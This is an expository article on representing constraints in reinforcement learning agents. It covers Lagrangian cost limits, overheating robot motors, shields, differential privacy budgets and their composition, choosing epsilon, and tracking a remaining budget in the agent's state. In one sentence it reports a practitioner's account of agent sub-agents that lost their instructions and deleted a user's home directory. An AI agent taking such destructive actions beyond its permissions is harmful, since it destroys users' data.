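# Representing privacy budgets and other ethical constraints in reinforcement learning agents

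## Constraints in reinforcement learning, physical and ethical

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward rarely covers everything the agent's designers want. A walking robot should also keep its motors from overheating, and a robot that works among patients should not disclose their private information. Engineers call such a requirement a constraint, meaning a condition the agent must meet even when breaking it would earn more reward. For a motor, the constraint is a temperature limit, which can be checked with a thermometer. Ethical constraints take other forms, such as a privacy budget (a cap on the total information a system may reveal about people), a prohibition with exceptions, or respect for people's preferences. Some of these are no harder to build into an agent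 than a limit on battery use, while others are much harder, for differing reasons.

### The parts of the problem

A four-legged robot that carries medical parcels from a hospital's laboratory to its wards can serve as an example. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, including its location, which parcel it is carrying, its battery charge and the temperature of each motor. In every state it picks an *action*, such as climbing the stairs or waiting for the lift. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions, and is usually random. At the foot of the stairs with warm motors, a policy might take the stairs with probability 0.3 and the lift with probability 0.7. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, here 10 points for a delivered parcel and a small deduction for every second. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end, here a twenty-minute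 delivery round. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on earlier ones, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process.

One more quantity does a lot of work in the theory. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often, in expectation, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)\Big]$$

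If the robot arrives at the stairs with warm motors twice per round on average, the pair "warm at the stairs, climb" has an occupancy of 0.6 and the pair "warm at the stairs, take the lift" has 1.4. Multiplying each pair's occupancy by its reward and adding everything up gives the policy's expected total reward, J_r(π). The same sum works for any other number that a designer attaches to single steps. (Many papers also discount later steps, so that a visit at step t counts γ^t times, with γ a little below 1. The example leaves this out.)

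### A limit as a price

A constraint enters the model as a second number of exactly this sort. Beside the reward, the designer defines a cost c(s,a) and a limit d, and asks for the best policy among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Altman set out in a 1999 book. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular ways to state a safety constraint, and attributes its popularity to cost having the same additive structure as reward.

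One example of a physical constraint is the rule "motor temperature at most 80 degrees". Sensors in the robot's legs read every motor many times a second, and the robot makes one decision per second. For each decision step, the cost function returns 1 if the hottest reading is above 80 and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of a round is the number of seconds with a hot motor. Read literally, the rule sets the limit d to 0. A designer could instead allow an average of two hot seconds per round, although a single round could then still have forty.

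To train the robot under this limit, most researchers turn to the Lagrangian method, which *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) calls the most commonly used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. The method puts a price λ on each unit of cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) spells out the convenience of this: any ordinary learning algorithm can now train on the adjusted reward r − λc, as if there were no constraint at all, while a second process adjusts the price. After each batch of rounds, with Ĵ_c for the average cost that the batch incurred and α for the size of the adjustment, the new price is

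$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier, which weights the penalty for violating a constraint, changes in proportion to the violation. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) takes this idea from Platt and Barr's 1988 work on neural networks.

Suppose the penalty per hot second is 0.5, α is 0.05, and the limit d is 2 hot seconds per round. Each hot second, spent hurrying up the stairs, gains the robot 0.8 points through earlier deliveries, so hurrying is worthwhile. If the next batch averages 14 hot seconds per round, the penalty rises by 0.05 × (14 − 2) = 0.6 to 1.1. Each hot second now loses the robot 0.3 points, and as training continues it stops hurrying. A batch with no hot seconds lowers the penalty by only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so after four such batches it is 0.7 and hurrying is worthwhile again.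 The steady solution is a penalty of 0.8, where the robot neither gains nor loses by hurrying and does it just often enough to average two hot seconds per round. Only a random policy can achieve this. If d were 0, the penalty could never fall, because no batch can have a negative number of hot seconds.

In theory, the method sacrifices nothing, because CMDPs have no "duality gap": the best result under the right penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) equals the best result under the original limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* cites this as the reason training reaches the optimal policy given unlimited data. In practice, training can oscillate as it does in the example. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even when there is only one multiplier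 to learn. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) attributes the oscillation in its automated vehicle experiments to the multiplier, which grows fast after violations and multiplies the size of each learning step. Those runs used one random seed, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is clear from the formula.

The cost can measure something other than heat. A hospital could assign a cost to each second that a patient's name is visible to visitors and train the robot in the same way, provided that something can detect, second by second, whether the name is visible.

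### What a temperature limit takes on a real robot

Engineers who work on overheating robot legs can measure the heat with a thermometer, but they have found it surprisingly awkward to work out how the robot should learn from the reading.

In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) worked with the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot that shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. Their training episodes last a few seconds, but a motor takes tens of minutes to heat up. A gait change that makes a motor give off 10 watts more heat raises its temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, although it raises the temperature at which the motor eventually settles by roughly 20 degrees. A penalty on the current temperature therefore barely separates a good gait from one that will overheat the motor. They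 instead penalised the temperature at which each motor would settle if the gait continued, which a model of heat flow through the robot predicts from the torques and joint speeds of about one second of walking. The penalty falls mainly on the hottest predictions, and the policy never receives a temperature reading. Carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s, the robot shut down after 19 minutes when trained without this penalty, but when trained with it walked for 174 minutes until the battery ran out, with its hottest motor still 14 °C below the threshold. The longer walk took place in a warmer room (26 °C against 22 °C), so room temperature does not explain the gain.

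Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, took the more obvious approach. They gave the policy the motor temperatures as input and penalised it when a motor heated too fast given how close it already was to a 60 °C limit. Because temperatures hardly change within an episode, they had to start many training episodes with the motors already near the limit. This also worked, but *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) reports that designers tend to weight temperature penalties heavily, and that robots trained this way move too cautiously even when their motors are cool.

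The motor limit is the standard example of an easy constraint, but it is easy only in that everyone agrees what would count as breaking it. Getting the agent to connect a breach with the behaviour that causes it took a model of heat flow in one case and carefully chosen starting states in the other. Any comparison with ethical constraints has to start from this difficulty, rather than assume that an agent will obey a physical limit because it can measure it.

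### Two things called physical constraints

The phrase "physical constraint" covers two different situations. A robot cannot walk through a wall, and no cost function is needed to stop it, because the probability of reaching the other side is zero in the model of its environment. But the robot can overheat its motor, and will if doing so increases its reward.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, reserves the term "physical constraints" for limits that cannot be violated, such as a concrete barrier across a road. A description of the world in which a vehicle has violated one is inconsistent. He distinguishes these constraints from norms, which are rules about which of the possible actions are permitted, required or prohibited. For example, a driver can run a red light but may face a sanction. He places temperature and battery charge among the "operating conditions" that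 an agent needs to keep working and must take steps to restore when they fail.

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the phrase "physical constraint" more loosely. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives examples that an agent can break, such as limits on temperature, contact force and speed, a minimum battery level, and a requirement to avoid moving obstacles. In the paper's experiments on simulated robots, the learner ignored the constraints, and the researchers counted how often it broke them.

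The physical and ethical constraints that designers have to write into an agent's objective are alike in that the agent is able to break them. A robot can overheat its motor or disclose a diagnosis. It can never pass through a wall, so nobody has to write that limit into its objective. From here on, a *physical constraint* is a limit on a measurable quantity of the agent or its surroundings, such as temperature, force or charge. A *normative constraint* is a limit that holds because a person, a law or a moral principle requires it, and that the agent is able to break.

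The definitions of physical and ethical constraints overlap. A hospital's rule that the robot must not walk faster than 1 m/s on a ward is a norm, but the robot's joint sensors can measure compliance with it, as they would for a physical limit. To predict how hard a constraint will be to represent, it is more useful to ask what measures it, who sets it, and whether it applies to one action, a whole episode or the policy than to ask whether it is physical or ethical.

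| Constraint on the delivery robot | What measures it | Who fixes it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors at most 80 °C | Thermometers | An engineer, with an eye to the shutdown point | Each step |
| At most 1 m/s on a ward | Joint sensors | The hospital | One action |
| Parcels only to the addressee | A badge reader, when people wear badges | Law and hospital rules | One action |
| At most two entries into patients' rooms per round | A door log | The head nurse | A whole episode |
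| Average waits on two wards within five minutes of each other | Delivery records over many rounds | Hospital management | The policy |

People choose the number in every row, including the first. The Go2 shuts down at about 86 °C, while Qian and colleagues trained their robot, a Unitree A1, to stay under 60 °C. An engineer can base the choice on a fact about materials, but a head nurse often has no such fact to use. Sometimes nobody has chosen a number. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues remark that in many cases system operators assume safety constraints without ever specifying them.

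The last column shows where a breach becomes visible. An observer can tell from a single action that the robot is walking too fast, but needs the record of a full round to count its visits to patients' rooms, and records of many rounds to tell whether one ward waits longer than another on average. In a formal sense, every constraint still concerns the policy. Wachi and colleagues cover seven common formulations, some with a limit at every step and others with a limit on the total, and write each as a condition f(π) ≤ 0 on the policy.

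### Enforced from outside or represented inside

A designer can also enforce a constraint without changing the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *shield*, a separate program that keeps a learning agent within a rule regardless of what the agent has learned. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the agent chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe.

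To keep a robot's motor below 80 °C, a shield must look more than one step ahead. If the motor has reached 78 °C halfway up the stairs, it may exceed the limit whatever the robot does next, in which case the shield should have intervened at the bottom. The shield therefore needs a rule in temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "always" and "until") and a coarse model of the surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the surroundings as an opponent in a game. They compute the states from which the robot can still follow the rule whatever the opponent does, and the shield blocks any action that would leave that set. The guarantee holds regardless of how the agent learns, provided the model is conservative.

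Shields can also enforce moral rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) discusses a "normative supervisor", a shield that checks the agent's chosen action against a set of moral rules. As with shields for motors, this requires that a program be able to decide whether the rules permit each action.

A shield does not make an agent take a constraint into account, as an experiment by Qian and colleagues shows. Their robot's built-in overheat protection stopped the policy trained without a temperature penalty after about seven minutes, when the front-left knee motor grew too hot. The policy trained with the penalty walked for more than 26 minutes under the same 3 kg load, until the battery was empty. They could not start both runs at the same temperature, but that hardly accounts for so large a gap. The protection worked as intended,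 but under the first policy the robot did not reach its destination. Similarly, a delivery robot whose only safeguard is a shield against disclosing names might stand at a ward door with no other way to find the right patient.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn of solutions that "lazily rely on the watchdog", and ask that the learned controller be aware of the constraints even where designers wrap it in a safety program, or shield. Training with the shield in place can partly achieve this. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the robot experiences the consequences of each correction during training and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary ones, and the shield stays on in use. An agent that has never encountered the forbidden actions may still take them once the shield is removed, so removing it tests whether the agent has learned the rule itself. *Autonomous Learning From Success and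 Failure* (2025) does this by switching off every intervention at evaluation, so that only the policy's own behaviour counts.

So a constraint is *enforced* when something outside the agent blocks the breach, and *represented* when it shapes what the agent itself learns or chooses. Designers often want both, and a representation can take several forms:

- A *cost* attaches a number to each step, as in the temperature rule.
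- A *state variable* puts the relevant quantity among the agent's observations, such as the motor temperatures or, in a method called Sauté RL that *SHAPO* (2026) uses for comparison, the part of a cost budget that is left.
- A *term on the whole policy* limits something that no sum of single steps yields, such as the variance of the total reward.
- A *logical rule* states in a formal language which sequences of events are allowed, and can drive a shield or feed into the agent's training.
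- *Written text* gives the rule in ordinary words to an agent built on a language model, for which Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, list constraints and budgets as inputs separate from the goal.

Written instructions are by far the easiest of these constraints to produce, but they do not guarantee that an agent will comply. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build agents for software engineering, concludes that instructions in a prompt may guide an agent but do not reliably enforce constraints. It recommends restricted permissions and human authorisation for the constraints that matter most. One participant described an incident in which several thousand sub-agents ran out of room for text, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

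## What a privacy budget measures and whose data it protects

A privacy budget sets a numerical limit on disclosure, much as a temperature limit does for heat. The measure comes from *differential privacy*, a definition computer scientists introduced in 2006. It compares what a system would release if one person's data were in its records with what it would release if those data were different or missing. If an outside observer could barely tell the two cases apart, the release reveals little about that person.

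### The definition and a worked example

Take a procedure M that receives a set of records and returns an output with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's entry, and for any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on anyone's data, so it is perfectly private but useless. Many versions add a small number δ to this limit, which *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes as the probability that the privacy loss is much worse than ε. Someone also has to decide what counts as one entry, which *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) calls the privacy unit. It could be a patient, a household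 or one day of a patient's stay.

The simplest procedure that meets the definition is *randomised response*, which survey researchers have used to ask about sensitive matters since 1965, before the definition existed. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its nurses have skipped a hand-hygiene check. Each nurse flips a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully. On tails she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Her answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A "yes" has probability 3/4 from a nurse who has skipped a check and 1/4 from one who has not, a ratio of 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. The hospital can still estimate the share of nurses who have skipped a check. A true share p produces "yes" answers at a rate of 1/4 + p/2, so if 35% of nurses answer "yes", the true share is about 20%.

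The ratio also limits what an observer can learn, because by Bayes' rule each answer multiplies the observer's odds by at most e^ε. A manager who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular nurse has skipped a check will raise that estimate to 75% after one "yes".

Suppose the manager asks the same nurse five times and she flips fresh coins each time. If all five answers are "yes", the odds rise from 1 to 3⁵ = 243, and the manager's belief rises from 50% to 99.6%. The loss is five times ln 3, or 5.49. A budget of ln 9 (about 2.20) would have allowed only two answers, after which the manager could be at most 90% sure. The nurse could have avoided the extra loss by remembering her first answer and repeating it, because differential privacy guarantees that no computation on an output can increase the loss unless it uses the original data again.

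### How losses add up

Basic composition is the rule that the privacy losses of separate releases add up. It holds even when the observer chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. This is convenient for designers of reinforcement learning agents, because a constrained Markov decision process also needs a cost for each step that adds up over an episode.

The sum is a worst case, however. Each of the nurse's answers has a one in four chance of pointing the wrong way, and a "yes" followed by a "no" leaves the manager back at 50%. On average an answer moves the log of the odds towards the truth by only 0.55, half of ln 3. Over many small releases this cancelling matters a great deal. "Advanced composition" exploits it by accepting a small δ. With k releases of ε each, the total is at most

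$$\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)k+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$$

A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 have a total ε of 10 under basic composition, but about 1.8 under this formula if δ is one in a million. For the nurse's five answers, the formula gives a higher total than basic composition, because it only helps when there are many releases and each reveals little.

*Rényi differential privacy* is a more flexible way to keep the accounts. Instead of recording only the worst possible ratio between the two cases, it records a kind of average of the ratio, with a setting α that determines how heavily the large ratios count:

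$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\Big(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big]$$

Here P and Q are the probabilities of the outputs with and without the change to one person's data. For one of the nurse's answers, the Rényi loss is 0.85 at α = 2. It approaches the average loss of 0.55 as α falls towards 1, and the worst case of 1.10 as α grows. At any fixed α, the losses of successive releases still add up. According to *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026), practitioners use Rényi privacy as an accounting tool and convert the total back to ordinary ε and δ for reporting. Rényi privacy is especially useful for bell-curve (Gaussian) noise, which has no finite strict ε because the ratio of P to Q can be arbitrarily large for very rare outputs.

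### Stopping when the budget runs out

Composition theorems originally assumed that the number of releases and the ε of each were fixed in advance. An agent that acts on what it has just observed cannot guarantee this. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking questions until an answer exceeds some threshold. The ε of this procedure cannot be known beforehand, because the analyst might ask any number of questions.

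Their solution is a *privacy filter*, a program that takes the total budget at the start and the ε of each release, then outputs either "continue" or "halt". They proved that a filter can simply add up the ε values spent so far and halt before the sum exceeds the budget. The advanced formula does not give a valid bound when an analyst chooses the ε values along the way, and their corrected filter had larger constants. They also studied the *privacy odometer*, which has no preset budget and shows a running upper limit on the loss so far. An odometer must sometimes give a slightly looser bound than a filter.

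*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) removed most of the penalty for flexibility with a filter that matches advanced composition, including its constants. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied filters that track the whole distribution of the loss instead of a single number, which should waste less of the budget. Such a filter can let through more loss than its stated budget if the analyst chooses questions strategically, although for the usual ε and δ the overshoot is at most a poly-logarithmic factor. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that two releases are enough for this overshoot to occur. Regehr and colleagues calculate the worst case by treating the analyst as a player who picks each question to maximise the total loss. This leads to a Bellman equation, the same kind of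 recursion that reinforcement learning uses to compute the value of a policy.

For an agent's designer, plain addition is the safe default. It wastes some budget, but the guarantee holds however the agent chooses its releases. A filter could save budget by counting only what the answers actually revealed, so that a "yes" and a "no" cancel, but then blocking an answer can itself reveal it. Suppose the nurse's budget is ln 9 and she has said "yes" twice. The filter would release a third answer if it is "no", which lowers the tally, and block it if it is "yes", so the manager could read the silence as a "yes". *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* develops filters that do count realised losses, and notes that they have to account for the loss from halting as well.

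### Protecting the people an agent learned from

Most research on private reinforcement learning protects the people whose data trained the agent. If the hospital's robot learns from a thousand patients, one per episode, when to bring medication and how long to wait at the bedside, someone might be able to work out one of those patients' conditions from how the robot later treats others.

Ordinary differential privacy does not suit this case. If a different patient had taken part in episode 300, the robot should have behaved differently in episode 300, since adapting to the patient is its job. He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, recall a proof from 2018 that a learner under the ordinary definition must lose a fixed amount of reward per episode forever, even when each episode is a single decision. Researchers therefore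 use *joint differential privacy*, which leaves the patient's own episode out of the comparison. Let U and U′ be two sequences of patients that differ only in patient k, and let M₋ₖ be everything the learner outputs except its actions towards patient k. Then for every set E of outcomes,

$$\Pr[M_{-k}(U)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_{-k}(U')\in E]+\delta$$

All the other patients could pool what they saw and still learn little about patient k.

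He and Zhou achieve this with two changes to the learner. It updates its policy only once per batch of episodes, because every update that uses a patient's data adds to the privacy loss. When it updates, it chooses at random among candidate estimates of future reward, favoring those that fit the data better, instead of always taking the best fit. He and Zhou measure the learner's performance by *regret*, the reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy. Without privacy, regret grows like √K. With their private learner, it grows like K^(3/5), which is about four times as much for a million episodes, ignoring constants. They also found errors in two earlier papers that claimed to reach √K for a related class of private learners.

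The idea was tested on a toy problem in which the agent sees six random bits and must choose four binary actions in the right order to earn a reward, with 243 possible rules for which actions are right. The table gives the number of episodes before the agent incurred 95% of its final regret, which is roughly when it stopped making mistakes that reduced its reward.

| Learner | Easy version | Hard version |
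|---|---|---|
| Not private, updates every episode | 13 | 31 |
| Not private, updates in batches | 24 | 34 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 37 | 87 |
| Private, ε = 5 | 127 | 218 |

He and Zhou present this as a proof of concept, and it shows that the random choice reduces performance more than the batching does. But neither budget is strict. At ε = 5 an observer's odds can still rise by a factor of 148, so we can infer little from the experiment about learning at ε = 1.

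Some learning algorithms may provide a degree of privacy without a separate privacy mechanism. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (Lu, Gajane and colleagues, 2026) proves that the random noise one algorithm adds to its estimates in order to try new actions also protects its users' privacy. This protection weakens quickly. For a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, and δ at one in a million, the paper's formula gives an ε of about 13 after 1,000 episodes and 54 after 10,000. The proof also covers only the rewards that a patient reports, and assumes that the states and actions stay the same. In a hospital, the state would contain the diagnosis, so the proof would not cover it.

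Joint differential privacy requires patients to trust the learner with their raw data. *Local differential privacy* does not. Each person's device scrambles the record of an episode before sending it, so that for any two possible records τ and τ′ and any set Y of messages,

$$\Pr[M(\tau)\in Y]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(\tau')\in Y]$$

The nurse's coin flip provides local privacy for a single bit. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (Richard, 2026) analyzes how local privacy affects a learner's performance. In its method for single-decision tasks, the device sends one bit for each possible state. Before randomization, the bit for the patient's actual state is 1 if the decision went well, and all other bits are 0. The device sends a true 1 correctly only half the time, and at ε = 1 it turns each 0 into a 1 with probability 0.27. With 100 states, a typical message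 contains about 27 false reports of success and at most one true report.

Richard proved that no method can do much better. For ε up to 1, local privacy multiplies the regret in single-decision tasks by about √S/ε, where S is the number of states. With 100 states and ε = 1, regret is about ten times higher. Because regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the learner then needs about a hundred times as many patients to reach the same average performance. Local privacy has this effect because it hides the state too, so the learner cannot tell which kind of patient a report of success came from. For tasks with several steps, his upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of the number of states times the number of steps.

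### Protecting the people an agent serves

None of this stops the robot from revealing a patient's diagnosis in the corridor. According to He and Zhou, joint privacy protects a user as long as she does not disclose the actions the agent took towards her. A patient whose robot arrives every evening with a box from the HIV clinic cannot keep those actions secret, because any visitor can see the box.

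A second privacy budget would limit what a deployed agent's behaviour reveals about the people around it. This budget is independent of the one for training. Training a robot entirely in simulation reveals nothing about any patient, and training it on patients' records with a very small ε reveals very little about any one patient, but in either case the robot's first delivery may reveal a diagnosis. If a patient's records helped to train the robot that now serves her, an observer who sees both the trained policy and the deliveries can combine them, and the privacy losses add.

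An earlier paper, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2022), goes some way towards protecting behaviour in use. It is motivated by people's wish to hide their decision-making from outsiders. Its method adds noise to an agent's estimates of how good each action is, so that someone who inspects them cannot easily tell which of two similar reward functions the agent is following. This protects the user's aims rather than anyone's training records. However, the method assumes an observer who reads the agent's internal values, whereas a visitor in a corridor sees only where the robot goes.

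The definition of differential privacy carries over to a deployed agent with little change. D and D′ become two versions of the ward that differ in one patient's condition, and the outputs become the actions a visitor can see. But the budget is awkward to apply to the agent's main task. If insulin deliveries had to satisfy ε = ln 3, the robot would have to bring insulin to a patient without diabetes at least a third as often as to a patient with it. A budget makes sense only for behaviour that the robot can vary without harming anyone, such as its route, the hour of its visit or what it says aloud. Some of this behaviour is best protected without randomness. For example, if every patient's medicine comes in the same closed box, the box reveals nothing. For the rest, the agent must decide when to use its budget, which is a separate planning problem.

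### Who chooses the number

Choosing ε is harder than enforcing it, which a program can do with simple arithmetic. A smaller ε means more noise, which can make a model much less accurate. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) cites an image classifier that reaches 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, when trained privately at ε = 8, compared with around 90% without privacy.

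The best-known official choice of ε is the US Census Bureau's for the 2020 census. In June 2021 the bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Test data released that April had used 12.2, and the bureau raised the figure after users complained about accuracy. Alabama had sued to stop the method, arguing that it would give the state false population figures, but federal judges declined to block it. Critics could also object that 19.61 protects too little, since in the worst case it lets an observer's odds rise by a factor of about 330 million. The bureau chose its figure by weighing complaints about accuracy against a promise of confidentiality, and no theorem could have determined the right balance.

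*Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) lists what a national statistical office should consider when setting a privacy budget: how sensitive the data are, how much the office trusts the people who will use them, and what the public thinks about privacy and usefulness. The paper recommends revisiting the budget because public opinion changes. It also calls for more practical examples of offices setting budgets by a rigorous method.

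*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that theorists favour an ε of 1 or less, while companies often use more than 7. It also converts ε into a theoretical limit on how often an attacker can correctly guess whether a person's record was in the data. The limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, which is close to chance, and exceeds 99% when ε is above 7. The formula is e^ε/(1+e^ε), the same one behind the nurse's coin, where ε = ln 3 gives 75%. Defenders of large budgets answer that the theory assumes an attacker who already knows nearly all the data, and that known attacks do much worse than 99% in practice. The same paper describes guidance from Google with three tiers: up to 1 is strong, up to 10 is a practical compromise, and anything above 10 is highly vulnerable. These tiers are a useful convention, but they don't justify accepting the same ε of 10 for a shopping history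 and a psychiatric record.

Privacy budgets from different systems are also hard to compare. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) found substantial variation among commercial values of ε, and had to convert them to a budget per user per day to compare them. The unit matters because daily budgets add up. A hospital that advertises ε = 1 per patient per day has promised only ε = 30 for a 30-day stay. The same paper quotes a warning from Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and her colleagues that reasoning about what the guarantee means "becomes unsound when ε is large".

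Critics conclude that ε has no agreed ethical meaning. Cyffers accepts that people find the number hard to interpret but doesn't blame differential privacy. She argues that privacy risk is hard to judge by any method and that older methods only hid the difficulty. Removing names from records, for example, looked safe until Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents in the 1990 US census. Cyffers compares ε to the accuracy of a classifier: few people could say what accuracy a given task requires, yet nobody proposes to stop measuring it. She also warns against treating a small ε as a goal in itself, because researchers can lower the figure by training a model mostly on "public" data that overlap with the private data and counting only the last stage against the budget.

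The protection a given ε provides depends on the question. In one of Cyffers's examples, the nurse has to name her favourite among 3,790 emoji instead of answering yes or no. At ε = ln 3, randomised response would give a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. Giving the true one 75% of the time, as with the yes-or-no question, would require an ε of about 9.3. Cyffers takes this as a sign that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks. But the manager's chance of guessing the true answer rises from 0.03% to 75% in the emoji case, compared with 50% to 75% in the yes-or-no case. If the list contained diagnoses instead of emoji, most patients would consider that a serious disclosure, and the higher ε would have been a fair warning.

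Cyffers is right that ε measures something real and that rival methods have the same problem, but her argument leaves open how much privacy loss is acceptable and who may decide. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) say that no standard approach exists, and they offer a way to put the question to people who don't know the mathematics. The data holder decides how high an adversary's odds of learning something sensitive may rise, then converts that limit into ε. A hospital might decide that a visitor who starts out 50% sure of a sensitive fact should never become more than 90% sure, which gives an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2. The hospital must also decide what to assume the visitor knows at the start. With the same ε, a visitor who starts at 1% could get no further than about 8%, and reaching 90% would require an ε of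 6.8. Patients and staff can debate these percentages, which they could not do with a bare ε. They may still disagree, as they might about how many times a night the robot may enter a patient's room.

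## Giving the agent its remaining privacy budget as part of its state

A hospital robot with a fixed privacy budget has to decide when to use it. A privacy filter only blocks releases once the budget runs out, so a robot that uses the whole budget in the first ten minutes of a round can release nothing useful in the last ten. To plan ahead, the robot needs to observe how much is left. Designers usually provide this through *state augmentation*, which means adding a quantity to the agent's observations.

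### A gauge for costs that add up

The delivery robot already observes one quantity of this kind, its battery charge. Suppose the hospital also allows it 10 units of energy per round, so that several robots can share a charger. Climbing the stairs takes 3 units and the lift takes 1. On two rounds the robot reaches the stairs at the same minute with the same parcel, but it has 7 units of its allowance left on the first and only 2 on the second. It has enough left to climb on the first round but not on the second. The robot can't work out its remaining allowance from its battery charge, because it may have started either round half charged. Unless its observations include the remaining allowance, the two situations can look identical, and the robot has to treat them alike.

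Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, supply the missing number, adapting an older idea from control theory. The agent starts each episode with the whole budget, z₀ = d, and subtracts the cost of each step:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c(s_t,a_t)$$

(The general version also discounts later costs.) The method then changes the reward so that the agent earns its ordinary reward while z is zero or more, and receives a large penalty at every step once z falls below zero. In theory the penalty is infinite, so a policy with a finite expected result must stay within the budget with probability 1, not just on average. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent stays overspent, and so checking the budget at every step is equivalent to checking it at the end.

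This change turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with one more state variable and no separate constraint, so ordinary learning algorithms can train on it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the whole family of methods in these terms. Sootla and colleagues left the learning algorithms unchanged and wrote a wrapper around the simulated environment that tracks the remaining budget and changes the reward.

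They tested the method on a pendulum that the agent must swing upright without lingering near a forbidden angle, with a budget of 30. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and evaluated the policies on 100 episodes. All three algorithms that received the remaining budget as part of their state stayed within the budget in every test episode, while the Lagrangian versions sometimes exceeded it. On a harder task with a double pendulum, the Lagrangian method met its limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

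In another experiment, on the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed z, the remaining budget, from the agent's observations. The agent then left much of its budget unused and did its task considerably worse, because it had to behave as if it might have little left. On the single pendulum, removing z made little difference, because every episode began in nearly the same position and the budget ran down in nearly the same way each time. Observing the remaining budget is therefore useful when spending varies between episodes, since the agent could follow a fixed plan if every episode were alike.

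Including the remaining budget in the state also lets an operator change the budget without retraining the agent, since the budget is only the starting value of z. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies on starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and these policies stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 when tested. A hospital that later wants a stricter limit could keep the same policy and lower the starting value.

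However, a computer can't work with an infinite penalty. Sootla and colleagues used a penalty of 200 on the double pendulum, and found that penalties of 10,000 or more led to more episodes with unusually high costs, probably because of numerical errors. In a more complicated navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. The method also doesn't prevent overspending during training, while the agent is still learning what triggers the penalty.

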